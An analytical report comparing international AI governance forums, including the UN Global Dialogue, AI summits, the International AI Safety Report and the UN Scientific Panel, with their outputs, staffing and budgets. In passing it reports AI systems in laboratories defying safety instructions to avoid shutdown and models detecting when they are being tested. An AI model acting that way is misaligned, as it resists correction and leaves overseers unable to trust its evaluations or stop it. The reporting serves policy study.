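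Control of the agenda is more spread out in the Global Dialogue than at a summit. The General Assembly fixed seven topics in advance. Its President then appointed two Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society for six months. They grouped the topics into four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, gaps in access and skills, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that they also invited states and other participants to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. A Co-Chair can therefore give a favourite subject more room but cannot remove safety from the programme, as a summit host could.

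The Dialogue also has continuing administrative support. The Secretary-General's office and the three UN bodies that staff the Panel form its joint secretariat, according to a United Nations (2026) notice. These existing offices have other work, but they will still be there when the Co-Chairs change.

### The first session, July 2026

Over 3,000 people took part in the Geneva session, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the Co-Chairs had earlier spoken of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. By the higher country count, about 84 percent of UN members sent a delegation, nearly six times the number of countries at Bletchley.

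The UN Panel presented its preliminary report, and participants then discussed the four themes. The second day ended with a session called "Dialogue of Dialogues" on how the many existing AI initiatives could complement one another.

Guterres asked for much more than the mandate covers. He wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify them, according to a United Nations transcript of the second day. Tanner and colleagues report that he also proposed a pledge on child safety, controls on autonomous weapons and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The EU's representative said an independent scientific baseline was needed and warned of a race to the bottom.

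Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, write that the United States was absent from the Dialogue, but Tanner and colleagues name a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke there about adoption and economic growth. The United States did attend, but it sent an official where many other countries sent a minister. Aneja and Gupta are still right that governments can agree on much without the United States but would have trouble applying those agreements to the American companies that build many of the most advanced models.

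Companies attended the Global Dialogue as one group among more than 1,000 organisations, including civil society and research bodies, and made no commitments comparable to those from Seoul. Some of their most prominent leaders had joined a different UN body that met the same week, the AI for Good Global Commission. The ITU launched it with the President of Rwanda and the head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include the heads of Nvidia and Amazon, a founder of Anthropic and several heads of state, and its priority is access for the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The UN can attract the people who run AI companies, but so far it has mainly brought them together to discuss access.

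### What the Co-Chairs concluded

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could contribute a great deal to development and welfare, provided governments weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need investment and cooperation.
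- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to work on the problem.

Few governments, if any, publicly reject any of these. They fall well short of what Guterres asked for, since none of the four includes common baselines or verification for advanced systems.

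Child protection is the most promising of the recurring themes for practical agreement. It stood out among them, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. G7 leaders had also called for a safer digital space for minors in June, with commitments on design and on AI-generated abuse material. If governments produce something concrete at the Dialogue, it may well be on child protection, which has little to do with the dangers that led to the Bletchley summit.

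The Co-Chairs wrote in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", a passage quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). "Institutional forms" is a diplomatic phrase for the disagreement over which organisations should do the work. The summary is the Co-Chairs' own account of what they heard. Governments did not negotiate it, so none of them has to defend it or act on it.

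### New York, May 2027

The Global Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The President of the General Assembly appointed its Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. South Korea has already hosted an AI summit.

They have a harder task than López and Tammsaar, because they must also try to get governments to agree on the common understandings before the Compact review in September. If they succeed, it would be the first text from the Dialogue that governments have agreed among themselves.

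The Geneva summit opens only seven weeks after the New York session, and the Compact review follows about three months later. Governments could use this timing, for example by negotiating a common position on incident reporting in New York and asking companies to sign up to it in Geneva. Velasco and colleagues recommended this sort of coordination, with aligned schedules and shared information. But the two meetings have different organisers, and neither organiser can instruct the other.

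The New York session is also the last that the General Assembly has authorised. Tanner and colleagues, reporting a discussion among policy specialists after the Geneva meeting, contrast this with the UN Panel, whose members serve three-year terms. Unless governments renew the Dialogue, the Panel could lose the political meeting where it presents its reports.

### Is talking enough?

The main criticism of the Dialogue is that people can only talk there. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, welcome the openness of the consultations and the attention to countries that Western governments have usually left out. But they point out that researchers and affected communities documented many of the harms under discussion years ago. They think the victims don't need another discussion, because the UN has no legal power to turn it into obligations for the companies and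 governments responsible. They also think speakers avoided naming who was responsible. Domestic surveillance and the use of AI in war were largely missing from the discussion.

They would have the Dialogue separate questions that need more discussion from harms that are already well documented, for which governments would develop mandatory disclosures, accountability requirements and enforceable limits. The Dialogue would also give regulators and civil society tools such as incident-reporting mechanisms and procurement standards, and regional meetings would influence its priorities throughout the year. Some of this is possible under the present mandate, since anyone can share a model contract or a reporting form, but mandatory disclosure is not possible because it needs a law or a treaty and someone to enforce it.

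The Dialogue's defenders mostly accept that it cannot impose anything, but they argue that a conversation among all governments is valuable in itself because it did not exist before. Guterres said at the opening that every country now had a seat at the table, and Annalena Baerbock, President of the General Assembly, said that the Dialogue would show that the UN was not "too slow to act", according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Tammsaar hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945, though the comparison is generous because those governments were negotiating a treaty.

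Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, accept that the OECD and the G7 can work faster on technical standards. But they argue that the UN is the only place where all the governments that regulate AI can meet the companies that build it and the people it affects. They would use the Dialogue's first two sessions to prepare a Global AI Governance Roadmap, with annexes on subjects such as testing frontier models and making national rules compatible. However, governments would have to negotiate the annexes, and the paper describes the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", so the negotiation would have to happen in some other process. The closest available process is the consultations before May 2027, which only have to identify priorities.

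In a later piece for the Center on International Cooperation, De Mooij concedes that the Dialogue's universal membership makes it hard for governments to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The specialists Tanner and colleagues heard from were also divided. Several were cautiously positive, and more than one saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. One suggested that the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

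The same criticism applies to the summits, whose declarations are no more binding than the Co-Chairs' summary. Companies can also abandon the Seoul commitments without a legal penalty. The summits' advantage is that participants have made promises specific enough for outsiders to check. But almost all of those promises came from Bletchley and Seoul, where the guest list was short, the subject was narrow and the American government was friendlier, so they tell us little about what Geneva will achieve. The Dialogue has had only one session, and nobody had asked governments to agree on anything there. The consultations before May 2027 will be a fairer test of it.

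| | Bletchley and Seoul summits | Paris and New Delhi summits | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 27 invited countries and the EU, plus the UK as host or co-host | Much larger guest lists; about 60 signatories in Paris and about 90 in New Delhi | Open to all 193 UN members; 163 sent delegations in 2026 |
| Agenda control | Host governments, which chose advanced AI | Host governments, which chose wider subjects | General Assembly sets the topics; Co-Chairs arrange them after consultations |
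| Outputs | Declarations, Safety Report, testing institutes, company safety commitments | Broad declarations, public-interest projects, company promises on usage data and languages | Co-Chairs' summary; common understandings due in 2027 |
| Follow-up | Next summit served as a deadline; no permanent staff | No formal review of earlier promises | Joint secretariat; Compact review in September 2027; no third session authorised yet |
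| Company presence | Leading developers attended and made commitments | More companies, with less demanding commitments | One group among many, with no company commitments |

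## How do the two international scientific assessments compare?

Each track has its own scientific assessment. A team led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, publishes the Safety Report ahead of the summits, and the UN Panel presents its reports at the Global Dialogue. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, so the two assessments are more closely linked than the institutions behind them. But they differ in who chooses the experts, what governments see before publication and how much of the text covers severe risks.

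### The Safety Report: governments comment, the writers decide

Governments at the Bletchley summit agreed that they needed a shared evidence base on advanced AI, and the British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report to provide it. The report's secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, according to the Office of the Chair's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Staff of Mila, the Quebec research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, share the secretariat's work.

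Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the process in the second edition. More than 30 writers draft the text, and outside specialists read early versions. The writers then send a combined draft to senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Panel members may give only technical feedback. The writers accept the comments they find convincing, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text.

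Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to its online summary (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The countries include China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States, although the US government signed the Bletchley Declaration. American universities are still well represented among the report's writers, almost all of whom work in North America or Europe.

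This arrangement protects the text from diplomatic bargaining, but it relies heavily on trust in one person. A government that thinks Bengio exaggerates the danger can object through its adviser, but the writers can overrule the adviser. No government has to defend the result, because the writers state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. An encyclopedia article, *International AI Safety Report*, dates the first full edition to 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and credits 96 experts. The team then published two shorter Key Updates so that readers didn't have to wait a year for new findings. The October 2025 update covered advances in reasoning models and the difficulty of monitoring them. The November update,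 which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished as *Second key update* (2025), covered safeguards and risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of AI companies with risk-management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, though it was unclear how well the frameworks worked.

The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and focuses on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio explains in his foreword that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower scope would complement the UN Panel, which did not yet have any members.

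As of early October 2026, there seems to be no public date or host for a third edition. Earlier editions came out before summits, which suggests the third would appear in the first half of 2027, before the Geneva summit. But no treaty or resolution obliges the British government to keep providing the secretariat, or anyone else to take over.

### The UN Panel: governments choose the experts, then step back

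The UN found its experts through an open call that ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN. Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* records that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applicants. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint them until February 2029. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* specified that the job is unpaid.

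The UN Panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight are from African countries, whereas three African governments nominated advisers to the Safety Report. Russia and Iran each have a national on the UN Panel but no adviser on the Safety Report. The Panel's members also come from a wider range of professions. On 3 March they elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

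The UN Panel's rules allow members who work for AI companies, though candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* lists a senior research director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at a Microsoft lab among the members. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and doubts that the Panel can fully escape the industry's influence. By contrast, none of the Safety Report's writers lists a large AI developer as an employer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that reviewed drafts, but they could not decide the content.

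The Panel's members were free to set their own procedures, and they published their first report as a broad consensus, much as the Advisory Body had done. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters.

In July 2026 the members said they planned thematic briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. The first brief, in September, followed the breach at Hugging Face and dealt with loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

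### How older scientific bodies deal with governments

Older bodies involve governments in scientific work in other ways. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, so a delegation can hold up a finding by objecting to its wording. Oweke writes that the politicisation of climate change has made this process increasingly difficult. Governments also approve summaries at the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). In both organisations, scientists assess the evidence and draft the reports, while a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, review and approval.

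The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly created in 1955, gives governments less control. Its member states send scientists, who review drafts and agree on the findings, but governments do not negotiate a summary line by line.

| | What governments do | Who decides the final text | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | The writers, under the chair | About a year so far, with shorter updates |
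| UN Panel | Appoint the members and hear from the co-chairs | The 40 members | One year, with briefs when members choose |
| IPCC | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Governments for the summary, scientists for the full report | Six to seven years |
| IPBES | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Governments for the summary, scientists for the full report | Three years |
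| UNSCEAR | Send scientists, who review drafts | The committee's scientists | No fixed cycle; the committee meets yearly and large studies take several years |

The UN Panel gives governments less access to its drafts than the Safety Report does. Governments' nominees read the Safety Report before publication, but the UN Panel does not have to show its drafts to any government. This is surprising because governments created the UN Panel by resolution, while the Safety Report depends on a loose series of summits. Governments influence the UN Panel when they appoint its members and could do so again when they decide whether to renew it.

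An IPCC-style process would be too slow for much of this work. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Even at the slower rate, the length of these tasks would double at least ten times during one IPCC cycle, if the trend lasted that long.

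Neither AI assessment requires governments to approve the text line by line. This makes the assessments faster, but it also makes it less awkward for a government to dispute a finding later. One possible compromise is an UNSCEAR-style review, in which scientists from member states would comment within a fixed period and the UN Panel would make the final decision. The Panel's members could adopt something like this themselves, since their procedures are still unsettled, although during the negotiations developed countries opposed giving governments any such channel.

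### The reports of February and July 2026

The UN had said that the Panel would present its first annual report in July 2026. The Panel presented a preliminary report instead, and the UN now expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The page and reference counts for the Safety Report below come from *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI.

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel's preliminary report, July 2026 |
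|---|---|---|
| Length | 220 pages | 58 pages |
| References | 1,451 | 386 |
| Review before publication | Specialists, government nominees, companies, civil society | No outside review described; wider consultation planned afterwards |
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control | A section on each, 22 pages in total | A box on cyberattacks and short passages on the others |
| Time from mandate to first publication | About six months to the interim version, 15 to the first full edition | 10 months from the founding resolution, 21 from the Global Digital Compact |

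The UN Panel's report is much shorter, but both reports have between six and seven references per page. The Panel's count is slightly inflated because its list repeats some works, including a paper on machine translation in healthcare that appears three times.

The two assessments agree on much of the general picture. Both find that AI is improving quickly and unevenly, and that safety testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Both also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments have to make decisions before good evidence is available. The UN Panel took this idea from the Safety Report, which it cites at least seven times.

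The UN Panel's report came out five months after the one by Bengio and colleagues and includes newer evidence. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in February, while the UN Panel gave a figure of over a billion in July. On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI to assist them. The UN Panel later reported that Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic tested in early 2026, found a serious flaw that human reviewers had missed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. With the help of advanced models, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

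#### Catastrophic risk

Bengio and colleagues devote far more space to the possible causes of a catastrophe than the other assessment does. They spend 22 pages on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks and loss of control, and about 50 more on managing risks. They report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They say that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically, and that some of the risks are uncertain but could be severe.

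The UN Panel's members use stronger language and support it with less argument. They say the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They also say that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. But only one paragraph is specifically about loss of control, and it doesn't estimate how likely loss of control is or when it might happen.

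Their sources for these claims are sometimes weak. They cite *Corrigibility*, a 2015 theoretical paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, for the statement that methods of retaining control remain underdeveloped. The claim may well be right, and the September brief on the Hugging Face breach gives it some support. But governments cannot learn what today's methods can do from a paper that old.

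The Panel makes more cautious claims about biological weapons than about loss of control. It finds that AI is progressively lowering the expertise someone would need, but lists the extent of the risk among the questions science cannot yet answer with confidence. Its mandate also limits what it can assess, because its members interpret the ban on military subjects as excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technology wherever it concerns the military. They can therefore consider terrorists and criminals but not a state weapons programme, even though all of them could use the same model. Bengio and colleagues have no such rule, but their table of contents doesn't include a chapter on military AI either.

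#### What only one of them covers

Much of the UN Panel's report covers subjects that Bengio and colleagues deliberately left out. It discusses AI's benefits as well as its harms. In India, for instance, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease that can cause blindness, through clinics that could treat those who needed it. In a Turkish experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48 percent, but the students who had relied on it did worse in later testing.

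Language is another subject that gets serious attention only from the UN Panel. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and AI models work well in few of them. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". For a health ministry in the region, this is a more immediate danger than a loss of control over AI. The Panel also covers children's rights, energy and water use, and the concentration of computing power. The United States hosts 75 percent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China hosts 15 percent.

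The Safety Report has a chapter on capabilities up to 2030 that uses scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. The UN Panel's section on possible futures is about half a page long and gives no dates or probabilities. Only the Safety Report discusses in detail technical safeguards and how societies could become more resilient to AI-related shocks. It would be more useful to government officials writing rules for the most advanced models, while the UN Panel's report would be more useful to those deciding whether to put AI into schools or hospitals.

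#### Advice and errors

The General Assembly told the UN Panel not to prescribe policy, and the Safety Report states that it makes no specific recommendations. The Panel's members interpret their instruction somewhat loosely, writing that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from regulating content to regulating the design of AI systems.

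They also comment on the choice of host, describing the summits and several other forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between companies, governments and scientists. This may be good advice, but they present no evidence comparing the options. They are themselves hosted by the UN, and they start from the premise that it is the foremost forum for risks of this scale.

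The Panel also repeats an old UN statistic without its qualifications, reporting that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The original count, by the Advisory Body, covered only seven initiatives outside the UN. Days after the Panel published its much broader claim, most of those countries had a chance to take part in the Global Dialogue.

Other mistakes also suggest haste. The members say in one place that over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but elsewhere they give the comparison year as 1940 and limit the claim to the United States. For a sentence about gains from AI tools in schools, they cite a 2017 study by Cristia and colleagues of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children computers. None of these mistakes changes the main findings, but outside reviewers would probably have caught some of them.

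### Comparing the two after one UN report

The Safety Report's greater depth does not show that the summits are a better host for science than the UN. Bengio's team had already published an interim version, a full edition and two updates before February 2026. The UN Panel's members first met in March, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, and published on 1 July. The Safety Report's interim version of May 2024 would be a fairer comparison, because it also came out a few months after work began. Even in that comparison, the UN Panel had an advantage, because it could build on the later Safety Report.

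A UN scientific body can work quickly once it exists. The Panel's experts took under four months to produce a first report, far less time than governments had spent setting up the Panel. Bengio's team avoided a long setup because a single government could start the work and choose the chair.

The UN Panel's report also provides some early evidence on its members' independence. The members discuss surveillance by governments, name the companies that dominate the supply of advanced chips, and cite a study of 37 countries which found that language models rate countries more favourably where the media are under tighter control. Governments would probably have weakened at least some of this if they had approved a summary line by line. Members from China, Russia and the United States accepted the report as a broad consensus, which suggests that serving in a personal capacity gave them real freedom,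 though outsiders cannot tell which points they disputed.

Agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than it appears, because they share some of the same contributors and sources. Bengio worked on both, and two other members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Mila, which helps to run the Safety Report, announced in *Mila's Founder, Yoshua Bengio, Co-Chairs First UN Scientific Panel Report on AI* that several people from its community had also contributed to the UN report. Governments therefore shouldn't treat the UN Panel's warning that safety testing is becoming unreliable as an independent discovery. It is still informative that the Panel's other 37 members, who come from a much wider range of countries and disciplines, were willing to include the warning in their report.

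The full UN report will allow a better comparison. If it is ready for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, the Panel's members will have had over a year to work, compared with under four months for the preliminary report. They will also have had time for the outside consultation that the preliminary report lacked. By then it should be clearer whether a third Safety Report is coming. If it isn't, the Panel will have to decide whether to expand its few pages on severe risks, which would leave less room for the subjects that only it covers.

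## Who pays for each option, and who staffs it?

The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue have no budget of their own, because the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates". The Assembly suggested drawing on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, where UN bodies coordinate their AI work. It also encouraged governments, companies, foundations and banks to contribute voluntarily, for example by paying for people from developing countries to travel to meetings.

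Some of the "existing resources" come from outside the UN's regular budget. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to draw on the working group. The ITU and UNESCO run that group's secretariat on extrabudgetary funds, according to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024).

### How a UN mandate normally gets money

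The regular budget pays for the UN's core work on peace and security, development and human rights. Every member state must pay a set share, and the United States has the largest, at 22 percent. The Secretary-General proposes a budget each year, expert advisers examine it, and all member states negotiate it in the General Assembly's Fifth Committee before the Assembly votes. Donors who make separate voluntary contributions can usually choose what they pay for.

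When governments propose something new, the UN Secretariat normally tells them what it will cost. In late 2024 the Fifth Committee considered five disarmament decisions that would together cost nearly $800,000 in 2025, according to a United Nations account of the meeting. One of them would create a 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The UN Secretary-General's *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39* records that a statement of costs was already available when governments backed the nuclear panel by 144 votes to 3 in an earlier committee. Governments created the AI Panel, which is almost twice as large as the nuclear panel, without setting aside any money.

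### Less money, and late

The Assembly created the AI Panel during UN80, a cost-cutting programme that Guterres launched in 2025. His first budget proposal for 2026 had 14,275 posts, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The UN document that revised it had 11,594 posts and a budget of about $3.24 billion. The Assembly eventually approved $3.45 billion, about 7 percent less than in 2025, according to the UN. The UN abolished 2,900 positions on 1 January 2026, and over 1,000 people had already signed separation agreements, according to figures UN officials gave the Fifth Committee the day before.

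An approved budget lets the UN spend money, but the cash comes from member states, many of which pay late. The UN collected a smaller share of its dues in 2025 than in any of the previous six years and began 2026 with no cash reserves, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*. Navarro (2026), in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, points out that cutting posts addresses only spending, not income. A smaller organisation can still run out of cash if its largest contributor doesn't pay.

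An Indian diplomat told the Fifth Committee that unpaid regular-budget dues had fallen to $1.46 billion by October 2026, from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and that one member state owed more than 90 percent of the unpaid amount. He didn't name the state, but Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget in September and still owed over $4 billion, including peacekeeping.

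An old accounting rule had made the shortage worse. The UN had to return unspent money to member states even if they had never paid it in, so cutting spending because of late payments could put it further in debt. The Assembly overhauled the rule on 30 June 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The change should help with cash, but it doesn't provide any staff for the Panel.

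A new mandate without its own budget line, such as the Panel's, can lose staff without a vote to cut its funding, because a manager who has lost several posts can recall the person working on AI. The UN80 post cuts do not apply directly to staff lent by the ITU and UNESCO, which have separate budgets. But they can affect the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the Panel's secretariat, because it is part of the UN Secretariat.

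### Sixteen posts requested, six recommended

That office had trouble getting staff even before UN80. It replaced the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, which had 11 positions in November 2024, two of them vacant. Three of the nine staff were junior professionals, whose own governments usually pay for them.

Guterres asked for about $2.7 million for the new office in 2025 and $3.4 million in 2026. The money would have funded 10 new posts and moved six others from voluntary funding to the regular budget. The request had no separate budget line for the AI panel or the dialogue. The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions recommended only the six transfers, because it wanted a clearer account of how the office would avoid duplicating the work of other UN bodies.

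The committee only advises. The Assembly made the decision on 24 December 2024, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, and seems to have stayed close to the committee's advice. Nine months later, Mishra and Manger (2025) wrote in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* that the office had secured "only a handful of posts" and relied heavily on voluntary funding. Guterres sought an increase for the office in his first proposal for 2026, according to a United Nations budget document, but he then cut his plans for the whole Secretariat, so the increase may not have been kept.

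The people who did the Panel's work in 2026 were therefore mostly unpaid or on loan. That staffing was enough to produce a short report, but it would be a weak basis for outside review, which the first report lacked. Somebody has to find reviewers, send them drafts and track how the members handle several hundred comments.

### What a summit costs its host

The government that hosts an AI summit pays for it, and other participants owe no dues. In January 2026 the Swiss government said its existing budget and third-party contributions would cover the Geneva summit (Swiss government, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). It later put the cost of the main event at around CHF 6 million, roughly twice what Guterres requested for his entire digital office in 2026.

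The full cost is probably higher, because the estimate covers only the main event and several Swiss ministries are preparing the summit. BAKOM has also announced earlier events and consultations called "Road to Geneva", and other organisations may pay for some of them.

Switzerland has kept costs down by leaving out a meeting of heads of state and government, and it will ask companies to contribute, according to the Swiss newspaper Blick. Leaders are expensive to protect, so the decision is understandable, but it also removes an audience that helped make companies keep their Seoul promises.

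The host's funding also ends soon after the event. Switzerland has no obligation to pay anyone in 2028 to check whether the promises made in Geneva were kept, and the United Arab Emirates will be preparing its own summit by then.

### The Safety Report depends on one institute

The British government houses the Safety Report's secretariat in its AI Security Institute, but no separate figure for the secretariat seems to be public. The institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Most of them test models or study safeguards rather than work on the report, but the secretariat can ask them whether a claim about a new model is plausible.

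The UN's digital office has no comparable technical staff. Most of the 16 posts in Guterres's request were for programme officers, coordinators and administrators. The Panel's members include experts, but they have other jobs and cannot run tests for it on demand. The lack of technical staff could matter a great deal for a brief on an unreleased model, though it matters little for a report that summarises published research.

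### What comparable bodies cost

The table's figures for UNSCEAR, the IPCC, IPBES and the IAEA are rounded and precise enough only to show each body's scale.

| Body | Job | Money per year | Staff | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | Scientific assessment and policy talks | No budget line | Borrowed | 2025–26 |
| UN digital office | Coordination, including support for both | $3.4 million requested | 16 posts requested, 6 recommended | Request for 2026 |
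| UNSCEAR | Assessment of radiation risks | Around $1 million, plus voluntary money | About five | Mid-2020s |
| IPCC | Assessment of climate science | Up to about CHF 10 million | Between 10 and 20 in the central secretariat | Mid-2020s |
| IPBES | Assessment of biodiversity science | Around $10 million | Between 10 and 20 in the central secretariat | Mid-2020s |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and research, with the Safety Report's secretariat | About £66 million | Over 100 technical staff | 2025 |
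| IAEA | Nuclear inspections, safety and technical help | Over €400 million, more than a third of it for verification | About 2,500 | Mid-2020s |

These budgets understate the cost of scientific assessment. The IPCC does not pay the hundreds of scientists who write for it, so their universities and governments pay for their time. Governments that supply a co-chair have also usually paid for the technical staff who support that co-chair's working group.

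A properly staffed AI panel would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million a year, based on the budget request for the UN's digital office. In that request, 16 posts would have cost $3.14 million in 2026, or about $196,000 each, so a secretariat of ten would cost around $2 million. For a separate UN working group on data governance, the Secretariat budgeted $156,900 for 48 trips, or about $3,300 per trip. At that price, bringing 40 members together twice a year would cost about $260,000. The total also includes some money for translation and outside review. A panel as elaborate as the IPCC might need $10 million.

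Even $3 million is less than 0.1% of the UN's regular budget, so governments could easily afford it. The difficulty is political, because the UN has just abolished 2,900 positions and has to explain why it is creating ten more.

An inspectorate would cost much more than a scientific panel. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on verification. An AI inspectorate might visit fewer sites, because only a few organisations train the most advanced models. But it would have to recruit engineers whom AI companies pay several times a UN salary, and it would need computing power to run its own tests. The British institute spends about half the IAEA's verification budget without sending inspectors abroad. A reasonable first guess for an international inspectorate is about €100 million a year, or 10 to 50 times the cost of a scientific panel, though the guess could easily be wrong by a factor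 of two.

### Are existing institutions cheaper?

People who favour existing institutions often say they are cheaper because a new function can share their buildings, payroll and lawyers. The UN figures partly support this. Guterres requested $2.7 million for the enlarged digital office itself and only about $178,000 for the extra office space, administrative help and utilities it would need in 2025. The advisers thought the UN could absorb the cost of the administrative help and utilities, about a third of the $178,000. They advised against the rest, for office alterations, because they opposed the new posts that would have needed the space. The Global Dialogue also saves money by meeting alongside other UN events. It met in the same week as the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026, and will meet around a UN forum on science and technology in New York in 2027.

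Salaries made up 86 percent of the digital office's request, and sharing a building doesn't reduce them. The saving from joining an existing institution is large for a small body, which would otherwise need its own accountant and lawyer for ten people, but it would be fairly small for an inspectorate with hundreds of specialists, whose salaries would be the main expense under any host.

Adding a function "within existing resources" saves the Assembly money mainly because other offices pay for the work or people do it unpaid. If the ITU lends someone to the Panel, the ITU still pays the salary and has one person fewer for its own work. A new function in an existing institution also shares that institution's cash problems, which a separately funded body might avoid.

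### Are host-paid processes better resourced but fragile?

The first half of this claim is right about science, where the Safety Report has a secretariat inside a well-funded technical institute and the UN Panel relies on help borrowed from elsewhere. It's less clearly right about the political forums, because a summit host pays for a large event but for very little between events.

Processes funded by a host country are fragile. A British minister could end support for the Safety Report in an ordinary spending review, without consulting any of the 29 countries that nominated advisers. Mila might continue part of the work, but somebody would have to replace the British money and staff.

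Like the AI summits, the UN can depend heavily on one country, since a single member state can create most of its cash shortage. The important difference is that UN dues are a legal obligation, whereas a country that stops hosting a summit owes nothing. In September 2026 the United States paid a large part of what it owed, and it still owes the rest. By the end of that month 141 member states had paid in full, five more than a year earlier. A function is therefore more likely to decline slowly at the UN than at the summits, where a host can end it at once.

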